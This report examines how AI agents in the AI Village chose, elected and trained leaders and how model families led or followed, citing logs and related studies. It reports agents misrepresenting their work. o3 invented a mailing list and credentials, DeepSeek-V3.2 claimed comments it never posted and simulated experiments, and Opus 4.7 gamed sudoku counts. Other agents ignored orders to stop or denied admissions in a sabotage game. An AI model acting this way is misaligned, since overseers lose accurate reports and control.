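
Kimi K2.6 later explained that it had also been condensing its memory when it missed its second cue. Opus 4.8 was interrupted by the scaffold in the same way, so these silences are not a sign that Kimi models are passive teammates. An agent leading a live event can become unavailable without warning, and another has to be ready to take its place.

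Shortly before the doors opened, Opus 4.8 noticed two advertisements among the posts on the guests' web page, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was looking after the page, had paused. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was outside the team and working on a different goal in the #rest room, read about the problem and hid the advertisements.

More than 70 people signed up for the 2026 showcase, and 15 came. For "Resonance" in 2025, the agents had found only eight sign-ups two days before the event, yet 23 people came. The log contains no explanation for the low turnout in 2026. AI Digest attributed weak fundraising that spring partly to the fading novelty of projects run by AI agents, which may also have reduced turnout. The 2026 team also worked without visitors in its chat and had only five days between receiving the goal and holding the event, compared with 33 for the 2025 team.

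## What happened when the agents had to choose a leader?

None of the agents that coordinated the public events seems to have held a title. Formal leadership is rarer in the Village, and the agents have tried it in three forms: a rota in June 2025, an election in January 2026 and, from May 2026, a leader they trained themselves.

### The June 2025 rota

On 19 June 2025, the day after "Resonance", the four agents (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) began a short holiday. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, an AI-written log, they read 13 responses to a feedback survey and found nine in favour of rotating the leadership, with scattered support for individual agents. The log has no information about who responded. If each agent answered once, that would account for only four responses, so people outside the team probably supplied most of them and may have been the ones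 who wanted rotation.

o3 drew up the calendar. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge from 24 to 29 June, followed by Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and finally o3 itself, for a week each. The log also quotes a farewell poem, apparently by o3, whose narrator once "crowned the memo as my throne" and now passes the job on.

It is unclear what the leader was supposed to do. The log has no list of the leader's powers, and on the second day of Sonnet's term the agents chose their next project by vote, after each had proposed three small programs. They picked a tool for scheduling meetings across time zones, but had second thoughts when a visitor pointed out that many already existed. On 26 June, when Sonnet had been in charge for two working days, the organisers told the agents to open rival merchandise shops and compete for the highest profit, which left little shared work for a leader to direct.

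### Choosing teammates for a debate

In the first week of September 2025, the organisers asked the agents to form two debating teams, with one agent as judge, and to choose their teammates "wisely". The Village then had seven agents: three Claude models, two OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The debates used the Asian Parliamentary format, with three speakers on each side, so the three Claude agents could have formed their own team.

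AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, an AI-written log, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the case for pausing the development of artificial general intelligence, and that o3 supported it by calculating that a 5% risk of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. The log doesn't list the teams, but at least one therefore seems to have mixed model families.

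The choice of teammates probably had little effect on who won. The agents completed ten debates in four days, and the opposition won seven. Speakers kept forfeiting their turns because they were busy preparing on their computers or missed a 30-second limit. By the end of the week, the agents had abandoned the debates to catalogue supposed software bugs, even though Binksmith had already reminded them of the goal and told them most of their earlier "bugs" were misclicks. The agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested, and the log contains no record of an agent calling the others back to debating.

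### The January 2026 election

On Monday 5 January 2026, the organisers posted the goal "Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!" Unlike the 2025 rota, this goal gave the leader a definite power. About 11 agents were running at the time, according to Tekofsky.

AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, another AI-written log, describes how several Claude and Gemini agents proposed their own voting procedures and candidate platforms. GPT-5 set out a detailed timetable with a ballot on Google Forms, but it never published the form its teammates were waiting for. The deadline passed at 10:35, and the agents waited another 50 minutes of their four-hour working day before giving up and voting in the chat at 11:25.

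The agents used approval voting, in which each voter may back as many candidates as it likes. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. If all 11 agents voted, only two withheld approval from each finalist, so at least five approved all three. Approval voting can separate candidates only if voters leave some out, and these voters left out very few.

The agents then held a quick runoff. DeepSeek received seven votes, one of its rivals received one, and the other received none.

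### Did agents vote for their own family?

AI Digest gives the vote totals without saying who voted for whom, but the totals rule out voting strictly by family. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only agent from its developer, so at least six of its seven runoff votes came from other families.

The runoff included candidates from both the Claude and Gemini families. Three OpenAI agents appear in the log that week. If there were no others, they and DeepSeek cast at most four of the eight votes, so Claude and Gemini agents cast at least four. Only one vote went to a Claude or Gemini candidate, so at least three Claude or Gemini agents voted for DeepSeek over a candidate from their own family.

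DeepSeek won again on Friday by nine votes to none. Gemini 2.5 Pro was standing against it and voted for it.

The first round is less informative because agents could approve their own family's candidate along with everyone else's, so a mild preference for their own family could have gone unnoticed. One week of voting also isn't enough to tell how the same agents would behave in a close race. The agents cast their first-day votes in the chat, so a researcher with access to AI Digest's dataset could look up each one and might also learn why the agents preferred DeepSeek, which isn't clear from the log.

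### What the elected leader did

DeepSeek-V3.2 chose an interactive fiction game as the week's goal. The next day, the agents' prompts still included the instruction to elect a leader, and they wondered whether they had to vote again. GPT-5.1, which held no office, settled the question by ruling that the leader's term lasted a week.

Other agents did most of the work on the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the losing candidates, put the files in an archive but made it private, which locked out the rest of the team. Once the others got in, they found syntax errors, duplicate scenes, missing content and broken links.

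The agents went through four repaired versions in three days. The first restored a missing scene but created dead ends. The second removed the dead ends but broke the endings. The third fixed the endings but included leftover development files, and the fourth had none of these problems.

Claude Opus 4.5 guided each version through checking and wrote six scenes from scratch because the backups contained only the scenes' labels. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 wrote programs to test the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent a day trying to package an archive, while Gemini 2.5 Pro posted every 45 seconds that it was waiting.

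All the testers approved the fourth version, and about half an hour before the deadline DeepSeek announced that the game was finished. The testers' approval is better evidence than the leader's announcement, because DeepSeek's later profile on AI Digest's site describes an agent that reports progress before it has the evidence. In one case, it claimed to have posted seven technical comments on GitHub, but Claude Opus 4.8 found none of them. The testers weren't fully reliable either. Several had reported that the game had no broken links, and then the next tester found serious faults.

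After its re-election on Friday, DeepSeek chose to have the team build a knowledge base about the Village. The team quickly merged 40 entries, but the finished archive was on DeepSeek's own computer, which the others could not reach. DeepSeek had a text-only setup, so it could not upload the file to Google Drive. It tried to post the file in the chat as 12 blocks of text, but the chat's length limit cut off the first block. When the day ended, several teammates were still waiting with programs ready to reassemble the file.

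So the leader decided what the team would make, while Opus 4.5 did much of the coordinating on the game. On the knowledge base, the leader became the bottleneck because of its unusual tools.

### Training a leader

In late May 2026, the organisers asked the agents in the #best room to make their own leader by fine-tuning an open model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a set of examples so that its outputs resemble them. The agents used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. They ran it through Tinker, an online training service.

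The team consisted of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, a July 2026 post on the organisers' blog, GPT-5.5 was the first to define the job, describing a manager who would hand out tasks rather than a leader with its own ideas about what the Village should do.

Opus 4.7 accepted this definition and suggested two very small models as the starting point, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, though Tinker did not offer the Llama model. While its teammates were still getting oriented, Opus 4.7 wrote ten example situations with the responses it wanted from the leader. One was about how to avoid forcing a consensus.

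Gemini 3.5 Flash then proposed a larger Qwen model, saying it would perform better. GPT-5.5 had said nothing in the meantime, but Opus 4.7 assumed that GPT-5.5 agreed with it. Opus ignored Gemini's proposal and told Kimi K2.6 that the team had almost reached a consensus and needed only Kimi's approval, which Kimi gave.

Opus 4.7 became the coordinator without being appointed, partly by speaking early and treating silence as consent. Gemini's concern about performance turned out to be justified, though the model it preferred might also have failed.

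The first training set had 35 examples. Opus 4.7 invented the situations in ten of them. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 took the other 25 from five days of Village history that Kimi had chosen as showing good leadership. The organisers note that even simple behaviours usually need hundreds or thousands of examples, and none of the agents' training sets for the small model had more than 89.

The first leader went live that day and stayed silent for eight minutes, according to AI Digest's *Temporary Fine-tuned Leader*. It spent its time working out what to click and never found the tool for sending messages. Opus 4.7 concluded that the examples, which were messages about coordination, were too unlike an agent's real prompt.

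The team trained ten more versions the next day and voted unanimously, though reluctantly, for version 10. This Qwen3-8B leader gave one coherent reply, then began posting the code for its tool calls as chat messages. It also sent the organisers the same complaint about the problem eight times in three minutes.

Binksmith told the agents to stop training small models and use Kimi K2.6, the most capable model they could fine-tune. The agents prompted the ordinary Kimi to behave like the leader they wanted, then trained a copy of it on the 22 distinct examples this produced. The organisers doubt that so few examples could teach a new ability, but 22 may have been enough to teach a style of giving orders. Putting the same examples in the prompt might have worked just as well, but would have cost more to run.

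Claude Opus 4.8 joined the Village on the day of the switch and found that the team's tests never gave the model the current goal. The new versions had been leaving blanks in their orders, which the agents had blamed on the training data. When Opus 4.8 added one line stating the goal, one version's score rose from 0.793 to 0.927, according to AI Digest's AI-written log.

The agents voted unanimously to keep this version as leader and, a day later, to keep its successor. The successor soon got stuck. It had opened the Village's website, where it could watch its own screen live, and it told the team that the leader was caught in a loop and needed a restart. Gemini had to explain twice that the leader was describing itself. After the leader closed the page, it proposed a toolkit for coordinating agents and assigned each part to a named teammate. The team finished it that day.

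### Five days under the fine-tuned leader

On 1 June, the organisers gave the leader a permanent place in the Village and posted a new goal, "Follow your leader!" Within minutes, the leader announced Village Pulse, a dashboard of statistics about the agents' activity, and told each teammate what to build.

The others complied quickly, according to AI Digest's log of the week. In the first 40 minutes, Kimi K2.6 built the commands for running the program, Opus 4.8 built the calculations, and GPT-5.5 built the web page. Gemini 3.5 Flash later removed a piece of code that could never run, which completed the team's test coverage.

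The leader issued several rounds of assignments a day, nearly always with the order "NO pausing. NO searching. NO standing by." AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* reports that the leader gave 3.7 more instructions an hour than it received, compared with about 0.4 for o3 in 2025.

The followers agreed to all 111 of the leader's requests that AI Digest counted and carried out 99% of them. The leader carried out about a third of the 12 requests they made of it. It also wrote and checked code itself, although its AI-written profile slightly exaggerates this. According to the profile, the leader caught a sorting bug, but in the message quoted there, the leader thanks Kimi K2.6 for finding it.

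By Friday evening, the agents had merged 60 sets of code changes and written 392 automated tests that ran every line of the program. Such coverage doesn't guarantee correct results. The organisers found that the dashboard looked roughly right, except that it counted their colleague Adam as one of the AI models.

### Why did nobody vote the leader out?

According to AI Village, the followers could have replaced the leader at any time. None of them tried, and the leader wrote in its notes at the end of the week that no one had called a replacement vote.

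The organisers offer two explanations. One is that the agents' habit of seeking consensus kept them from removing a leader they had trained to build consensus. The other is that the leader drove them so hard that they never stopped to consider whether it was a good leader.

The shortage of time is hard to reconcile with what happened on Friday. The leader ran out of credits and was gone for about an hour, during which its teammates merged eight sets of changes and reviewed one another's code. Opus 4.8 also paused repeatedly that day despite the leader's orders, and Gemini 3.5 Flash often spent several turns searching the chat for new instructions. The agents had idle moments but didn't use them to assess the leader. Some of the pressure to keep working also came from the scaffold, which sends idle agents automatic reminders.

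The evidence for a consensus habit is stronger. The agents had unanimously approved three versions of the leader, the first reluctantly, and during the week they praised it without reservation. But when the organisers asked separate copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash a general question about leadership, both argued against micromanagement. The followers may have held the same view and kept quiet, or their long history in the Village may have changed what they wanted. The organisers think such a change is possible but say a single run can't settle whether it happened.

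A simpler explanation is that the agents were following the organisers' instructions, which set them the goal of following the leader. An agent that takes this goal literally has good reason to carry out the leader's requests and little reason to call a vote, particularly when the project is going well. This alone would explain how the agents behaved that week, even if they placed no special value on consensus. To tell the two explanations apart, the organisers would have to run the same team under a neutral goal or give it a leader whose orders were plainly harmful.

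Other agents have also been reluctant to remove group members, even when they had stronger reasons to. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery that may be unable to support them all. Each round, they decide how much to catch, write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. They readily draft laws that would remove a member to save the group, but almost never pass them. The Village's followers never even proposed removing their leader, although it would have lost only its job and not its share of the food.

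### Elected leaders in a controlled game

The Village has no comparison group, so we can't tell from its elections whether having a leader helped. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AgentElect, a simulation in which eight or 20 agents live off a shared resource such as a stock of fish.

Each agent wants a large catch, but the stock has to recover for the next round. After each harvest, whatever is left multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a fixed maximum. The sustainable catch per agent is

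ψ = max((Sρ − M) / (kρ), 0)

where S is the current stock, M the maximum, k the number of agents and ρ the growth factor. Take a full stock of 100, eight agents and average growth of 2. Each agent can catch 6.25 fish, because the remaining 50 then double to 100. If the agents catch more than this, the stock starts to shrink, and the game ends early if it falls below a minimum of about five.

The researchers compared groups with no leader, groups with one fixed leader and groups that held an election in every round. In the groups with elections, four candidates wrote policies, the other agents voted, and the candidate with the most votes won. The agents then chose their catches privately and discussed the results. Only the leader saw what everyone had caught, and it could lie about the catches in its report.

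A prompt gave each leader or candidate a personality. Altruistic ones put the group's catch above their own, prosocial ones aimed for a good result for the group, individualistic ones looked after themselves, and competitive ones tried to do better than the others. The voters had no such instructions.

The experiment covered 640 simulations of up to six rounds, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Overall, groups with an elected leader caught 55.4% more than groups without a leader and survived 128.6% longer. They also caught 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader and survived about 35% longer. The table shows the results for eight GPT-4o agents prompted to be honest.

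| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 |
| Fixed, average of all four personalities | 167.2 | 3.8 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 |
| Elected, average | 178.6 | 4.5 |

A fixed prosocial leader did better here than elections. The average for fixed leaders is lower because it includes the competitive leader, whose groups collapsed almost at once. Elections therefore seem to help mainly by protecting groups against a bad leader, and Faulkner and colleagues interpret them the same way. But catches were less equal in the elected groups, partly because competitive candidates took large shares while altruists took very little.

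The comparison with leaderless groups may also overstate the benefit of voting. Those groups contained only neutral agents, but half the members of an eight-agent elected group were candidates with strong personalities, and some of them fished sparingly whether or not they won. Elected groups may have lasted longer partly because of who was in them. A fairer control would keep the same four candidates and choose the leader at random.

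The voters generally chose sensible leaders. Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often got none, although individualistic candidates did fairly well with Gemini 2.5 Flash when the prompts allowed deception. Losing candidates still took part in the discussions, where agents referred to competitive candidates or invited them to speak about as often as prosocial ones, with no statistically significant difference. Opus 4.5 similarly had influence in the January game project without holding a leadership position.

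Each AgentElect group ran on copies of one model, so the results don't show how different families would vote on one another. The Village could still try holding elections on a schedule, as AgentElect does every round, whether or not anyone is unhappy. The agents who built Village Pulse would have had to call an election themselves.

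## Which model families led, followed or went their own way?

For most of its history the Village has had no official leader, yet some agents have given far more instructions than others. In a review of 2025, Tekofsky wrote that Claude agents led on nearly every goal, OpenAI agents tended to disregard the goal and distract others, and Gemini agents failed in the most surprising ways.

### Talking and directing

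Chat volume is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor guide to leadership. Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers* compared 12 agents over about 24 weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent the most messages, while GPT-4.1 posted more per hour than any agent except o4-mini, which was there for only two hours. Tekofsky attributes the differences mostly to the scaffold and to API speed (how fast each developer's service returns a model's replies). A faster model gets more turns per hour, so it has more chances to post.

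Later totals fit this explanation. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* counts 43,181 messages from that agent, three and a half times the 12,325 that AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* counts for its agent. Gemini also took far more computer actions. It sent 12 messages per 100 actions, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 13 and o3's 11. Claude Opus 4 sent about 25, so speed doesn't explain all the differences.

AI Digest also counts how often each agent asks a teammate to do something, and whether the teammate agrees and does it. An agent's net directing rate is the number of requests it made minus the number it received, divided by its hours in the Village. For o3, this is (192 − 51) / 520, or about +0.3 requests an hour.

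| Agent | Requests made | Requests received | Share it agreed to | Share it carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 192 | 51 | 100% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 116 | 99% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 40 | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 116 | 90% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 323 | 223 | 91% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 450 | 96% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 119 | 332 | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95 | 74 | 87% | 84% |
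| Claude Fable 5 | 127 | 81 | 83% | 81% |

The agents that sent the most messages were often not the ones in charge. GPT-4.1 sent 46 messages an hour but received more requests than it made. According to AI Digest, the fine-tuned leader in June 2026 gave far more orders than any other agent but posted only about as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash. This is possible because one message can assign work to a whole team.

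These counts appear to stop in early July 2026, since they leave out GPT-5.6 Terra, which joined on 9 July, and the agents that came after it. They also probably don't distinguish pleas for help from orders.

### Claude: the best results, at first without giving orders

Tekofsky names a top agent for six of the 16 goals in 2025. Four of the six were Claude models.

| Goal | Top agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
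| Charity fundraiser | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Raised most of the money |
| Merchandise shops | Claude Opus 4 | $126 profit, against about $40 for competitors |
| Playing games | Claude Opus 4 | The only win that took skill |
| Debates | o3 | Won the most debates |
| Substack blogs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 subscribers in a week |
| Chess | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Won by using Stockfish, a chess program |

It is unclear which model won the games contest. AI Digest's AI-written timeline lists Claude Opus 4.1 as the likely winner, partly for finishing a game of mahjong solitaire. But in an early 2026 interview, Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky recalled that a Claude agent in that contest praised its own mahjong moves even though it had never matched a tile.

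Four wins out of six is also only one or two more than Claude agents would be expected to win by chance, since they usually made up between two-fifths and half of the team. The margins are better evidence. Opus 4 made about three times as much profit as its competitors, and Opus 4.5 later played 15 chess matches while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight.

The Claude agents' rivals often fell behind through their own mistakes. In the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro never managed to list a product, and for a while o3 was the only agent without a shop. During the week of games, Gemini tried about 20 and declared them all broken, while o3 searched for a spreadsheet. A 2025 post by AI Village describes the Claude agents as the only ones that consistently kept working on the task. This persistence may explain much of their lead.

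They also exaggerated. Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests in a benchmark the agents had designed, but Tekofsky found that it had done only a fraction of them. The AI-written story in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* nevertheless credits it with 52 tests.

These agents got the best results without becoming coordinators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received nearly five requests for each one it made, although its AI-written profile says it gravitated towards coordination. Opus 4 received ten for each one it made. Opus 4.1's own website, AI Village's *Claude Opus 4.1*, describes an agent that thrives on "harmonizing teams", but in AI Digest's counts Opus 4.1 made about as many requests as it received.

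Some later Claude models did more directing. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all made more requests than they received, though Haiku 4.5 received more than it made, with a net rate of −0.7 among the agents in the #rest room. Even the same model seems to have directed more as the team around it changed. Opus 4.5's net rate was +0.1 in the counts up to February 2026 and +0.3 in a later count for #rest.

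In the interview, Tekofsky described successive Claude models as very similar in personality, apart from Haiku, which was always in a hurry. Persistence is their most clearly recurring trait, but it could go wrong. According to AI Digest, Opus 4.7 recorded 32,700 sudoku "completions" and later called the total almost pure volume gaming. As a counterexample to this persistence, Kozobarich reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising progress during a run of short, technically broken sessions and then quit 80 minutes early.

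It's harder to say whether Claude agents still get the best results. From July to November 2026, each agent had a different goal, so nobody could rank them directly. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the agent made a profit of about $360 from roughly 20 orders in four months of running a merchandise shop. Opus 4 had made $126 in under three weeks while competing against other agents, and visitors could still write in the chat for part of that time. Fable 5 spent much of its time helping other agents and writing stories to go with its products.

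### OpenAI: from giving orders to keeping records

o3 was the most active director of 2025. Its teammates agreed to 96% of its requests but carried out only 71%. Some of the jobs were impossible, such as looking up its imaginary mailing list. Tekofsky points out that o3 was also unusually persuasive, winning both the debates and games of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation.

o3's inventions were not simply a product of its long history in the Village. Tekofsky ran a separate test in which agents with no memories had to open a Twitter account. The Claude agents refused or were stopped by an anti-bot check, GPT-5 kept trying, and o3 reported a made-up username and password. This is only one small test, but it suggests that o3 would have invented things even with a fresh start. It also revealed a clear difference between two OpenAI models given the same task.

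o3 regularly abandoned the assigned goal to work on spreadsheets. According to AI Digest, it spent dozens of sessions in August 2025 scrolling through a spreadsheet's version history in search of an older document.

In late November, when the goal was to write blogs, o3 drew other agents into its projects. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a report from that week, found that the Village spent most of its time trying to repair software from October's poverty project, apparently because the agents were following o3. The organisers removed o3 at the end of the month, after it had spread false information for months. On its last day, o3 was still packaging files from the poverty project.

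No agent immediately replaced o3 as the main source of instructions. In the counts up to February 2026, none of the agents that outlasted o3 had a net rate above +0.1, and even DeepSeek-V3.2, which won the January election, was near zero.

Like o3, GPT-5 tended to make spreadsheets, but it gave fewer orders. It began its first goal by creating one, and Tekofsky reports that both agents neglected goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. GPT-5 carried out only 62% of its teammates' requests, the lowest share in the first table.

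This habit lasted into 2026. AI Digest's *GPT-5* describes how GPT-5 documented everything with screenshots and digital fingerprints until Binksmith stepped in and the agent agreed that its "evidence discipline" was overbearing. In July its goal was to play harmless pranks on the Village. It made some, including web pages with surprises that appeared only in print preview, but it also posted hundreds of updates on whether its pages had gone live.

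Tekofsky's review presents GPT-5.2 as a clear improvement, with no sign of o3's habits of inventing resources and abandoning goals to work on spreadsheets. GPT-5.2 joined only on 12 December 2025, so this judgement is based on a few weeks of observation.

The longer record supports half of it. AI Digest's *GPT-5.2* describes an agent that checks its claims and openly corrects its mistakes, with nothing like o3's invented phone or budget. But it also describes the agent drifting from its goal, which from July 2026 was to get as many YouTube views as possible. When people who weren't logged in could not watch its videos, GPT-5.2 stopped uploading and spent months collecting proof of the problem, ending with about 188 views.

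GPT-5.1 also appointed itself archivist and auditor, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.1*. The drift therefore seems to have continued through at least three upgrades after o3, though the later models focused on proof instead of spreadsheets. These agents shared a chat for months and could have picked up the habit from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 also began attaching digital fingerprints to its work, so the practice had spread beyond OpenAI's models.

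The claim that OpenAI agents distract others fits the newer ones less well. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* reports that Terra sent 467 messages in 838 hours, about one every two hours. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes a similarly cautious agent that waited for consent and produced very little. In November 2026, Luna's caution helped it find ten records whose posts weren't written by the agents they were supposed to document. Neither agent resembles GPT-4.1 or o3, though agents from other developers had also become quieter by then.

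### Gemini: willing followers that sometimes took charge

Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 requests, more than any other agent in the first table, and carried out 88% of them. But it sometimes tried to take charge. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* how it made itself coordinator of the 2025 poverty project and told a teammate, "Your goal is countermanded". On another occasion, it led the agents through a week of debugging in which they recorded 26 supposed bugs.

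Gemini's closest working partners changed with the project. In August 2025, Gemini and o3 were both caught up in the team's search for a missing data sheet, which existed but was untitled because o3 had forgotten to name it. From July 2026, Gemini wrote serial novels with Claude Opus 4.8 as its publisher. Gemini pasted chapters into the chat because its command line was broken, and Opus 4.8 formatted them, changed duplicate titles and caught continuity errors. Gemini still decided what to write, so it wasn't simply following Claude.

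Gemini 2.5 Pro also expressed despair, which later Gemini models mostly have not. In 2025 it published a plea for help because it believed it was trapped, when it was actually misclicking. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without expressing distress. During the chess tournament, however, it came to the odd conclusion that a tired human was pressing its buttons, and it used a tool for requesting human help to ask that person to get some coffee.

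Gemini 3 Pro was also less of a follower. It posted only about six messages an hour and made slightly more requests than it received. In group projects it took on technical work and checking, such as testing the January 2026 game and catching the wrong park address.

Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to taking requests. AI Digest calls it a "tireless implementer". It received nearly three requests for each one it made, and carried out 90% of those it received. It posted on GitHub for other agents so often that this distracted it from its own goal of gaining Twitter followers, and an organiser told it to stop. It also announced results too early. GPT-5.5 once caught Gemini using a script based on Gemini's own expectations instead of really evaluating 160 items.

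Gemini 3.5 Flash also received more requests than it made, so three of the four Gemini models in the counts were mostly followers. Gemini 3.1 Pro still turned down only 3% of requests, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the newer Claude and OpenAI agents in the first table turned down roughly 10 to 17%.

### DeepSeek-V3.2: directing and doing errands

By mid-2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest net directing rate among the agents in #rest, at +1.0, and also posted the most messages. Its text-only setup probably accounts for some of its requests, but it had the same setup before February 2026, when its rate was about zero, so the setup alone can't explain the increase.

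DeepSeek-V3.2 also spent much of its time doing errands for its teammates. AI Digest's *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model split archives into blocks of text to send to them over chat. It rechecked Claude Opus 5's work in graph theory and ran experiments for Kimi K2.6, but later admitted that it had simulated some of these because it couldn't access the models it was supposed to test. For one forecasting project, it wrote programs that would start as soon as GPT-5 posted a link, but GPT-5 never posted one.

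When DeepSeek chose its own methods, it often counted things of little value. From July to November 2026, its goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village, and it gave itself points for the quality of those relationships. Its score fell from 98 to about 30 after Claude Opus 4.8 found that DeepSeek's GitHub comments were missing. DeepSeek did better when the task was small and a teammate could check the result.

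DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a net rate of about zero, but it joined shortly before the counts seem to stop, so it is too early to call either directing or running errands a family trait.

### Kimi and Grok

Kimi K2.6 received more requests than it made. Its net rate of −0.5 was the lowest among the agents in #best, and the rate fell to −1.1 during the week of Village Pulse. The leader giving the orders that week was a fine-tuned Kimi K2.6. Two agents built on the same model were therefore at opposite ends of the ranking, which is good evidence that an agent's role doesn't depend only on its model family.

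Grok 4 was in the Village for about ten weeks, from August to October 2025. Tekofsky says the organisers retired it because it could not work out how to call the tools. When the agents built personal websites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to make Grok's. These problems are better evidence about the scaffold than about how a Grok model would behave in a team if its tools worked.

### Three agents told to stop

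GPT-5's notes list GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as leaders of the November 2026 count of the world's AI agents, with Gemini 4 Carbon as tiebreaker. According to the notes, only these three could post in a private planning room. Since the organisers control the rooms, they probably approved the arrangement, so it isn't clear evidence of emergent leadership.

The project allowed a rare comparison of how agents from different families responded when told to stop. GPT-5.2 reviewed dozens of proposed changes that nobody had assigned to it, but waited for assignments after GPT-6 Astra told it to stop. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reviewed and merged work without permission. Astra stopped it several times, and it promised to obey each time, but it later acted on a publishing order meant for another agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept posting that it was "monitoring" the project, including eight times after the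 leaders' second request to stop.

All three models were willing to help, but only GPT-5.2 reliably stayed within its role after a correction. This may be weak evidence of how the wider model families behave.

By late 2026, AI Digest's roster listed 20 Claude models, 20 OpenAI, seven Gemini, three DeepSeek, three Kimi and two Grok. The last column below gives the number of models with request counts, out of all that had taken part.

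| Family | Usual role | Counterexample | Models counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Keeps working on the goal; several newer models also direct others | Sonnet 4.5 quit early; Haiku 4.5 mostly took requests | 13 of 20 |
| OpenAI | Keeps records and checks work, sometimes instead of pursuing the goal | GPT-4o mostly paused; o3 also directed the team | 10 of 20 |
| Gemini | Takes requests and carries them out | 3 Pro made slightly more requests than it received | 4 of 7 |
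| DeepSeek | V3.2 makes many requests and does errands | V4-Pro made about as many requests as it received | 2 of 3 |
| Kimi | K2.6 takes requests | The fine-tuned K2.6 gave orders | 1 of 3 |
| Grok | Unclear, because Grok 4 could not use the tools | None recorded | 1 of 2 |

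## Why did some teammates' claims take over the team while others were ignored?

An agent can direct a team only if its teammates act on what it tells them. In June 2025, the four agents organising "Resonance" spent four days looking for a mailing list that o3 had made up. In the same weeks, they ignored a picture for the story that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made and emailed to all of them.

### The list and the picture

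o3 mentioned a list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Any agent that came across the file would see a document with the right title and no names in it, which looks more like lost data than an invention.

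All four agents then tried to recover the names. Several humans told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and found the addresses of the agents and the organisers' help desk. Sonnet did something similar and added three contacts at venues, and o3 eventually added some local media. The agents gave up after four days. Tekofsky estimates that each of them spent more than eight hours on the search, which was practically all their working time, since the Village then ran for two hours a day.

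Most of Gemini's pictures never left its computer. It first tried to post one in the chat as a long string of characters that teammates could turn back into an image, but the chat cut the string short. It then emailed one picture to every agent. The email arrived, but nobody used the picture, and Gemini never sent the others. The organisers found them on its hard drive after the event and admired them, so poor quality probably isn't why they went unused.

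The organisers could not say why the list stayed in the team's collective memory and the picture didn't. The comparison is also uneven, because the list was a claim for teammates to believe, while the picture was work for them to use. Other episodes and some experiments help narrow down the causes.

### Agreeing with a confident teammate

Tekofsky attributes the search to "sycophantic agreement", the tendency of language models to go along with what someone tells them. o3 was forceful, and its teammates tended to accept its claims.

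A game in March 2026 shows this more clearly, because the agents could check the facts. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how 12 agents built a role-playing game while each secretly rolled a die every day. An agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to sneak a reference to eggs into the role-playing game.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. According to Kozobarich, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt that it existed. Claude Opus 4.5, which had noticed the admission first, apologised for spreading unverified information.

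In the same game, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed that the spacing in GPT-5's code contained the word "EGG". It found the word only by making up its own way of turning spaces into letters, and GPT-5 was never a saboteur. Every other agent still voted with DeepSeek to remove GPT-5 for the day. They were already suspicious because technical problems had kept GPT-5 quiet the day before, so DeepSeek's claim was something they half expected.

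Experiments also suggest that plausible claims spread more easily. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models tested adopted other participants' answers, but mainly when those answers were close to their own. Ten participants were often no more persuasive than five. An event team would normally have a guest list, so o3's claim did not need much support.

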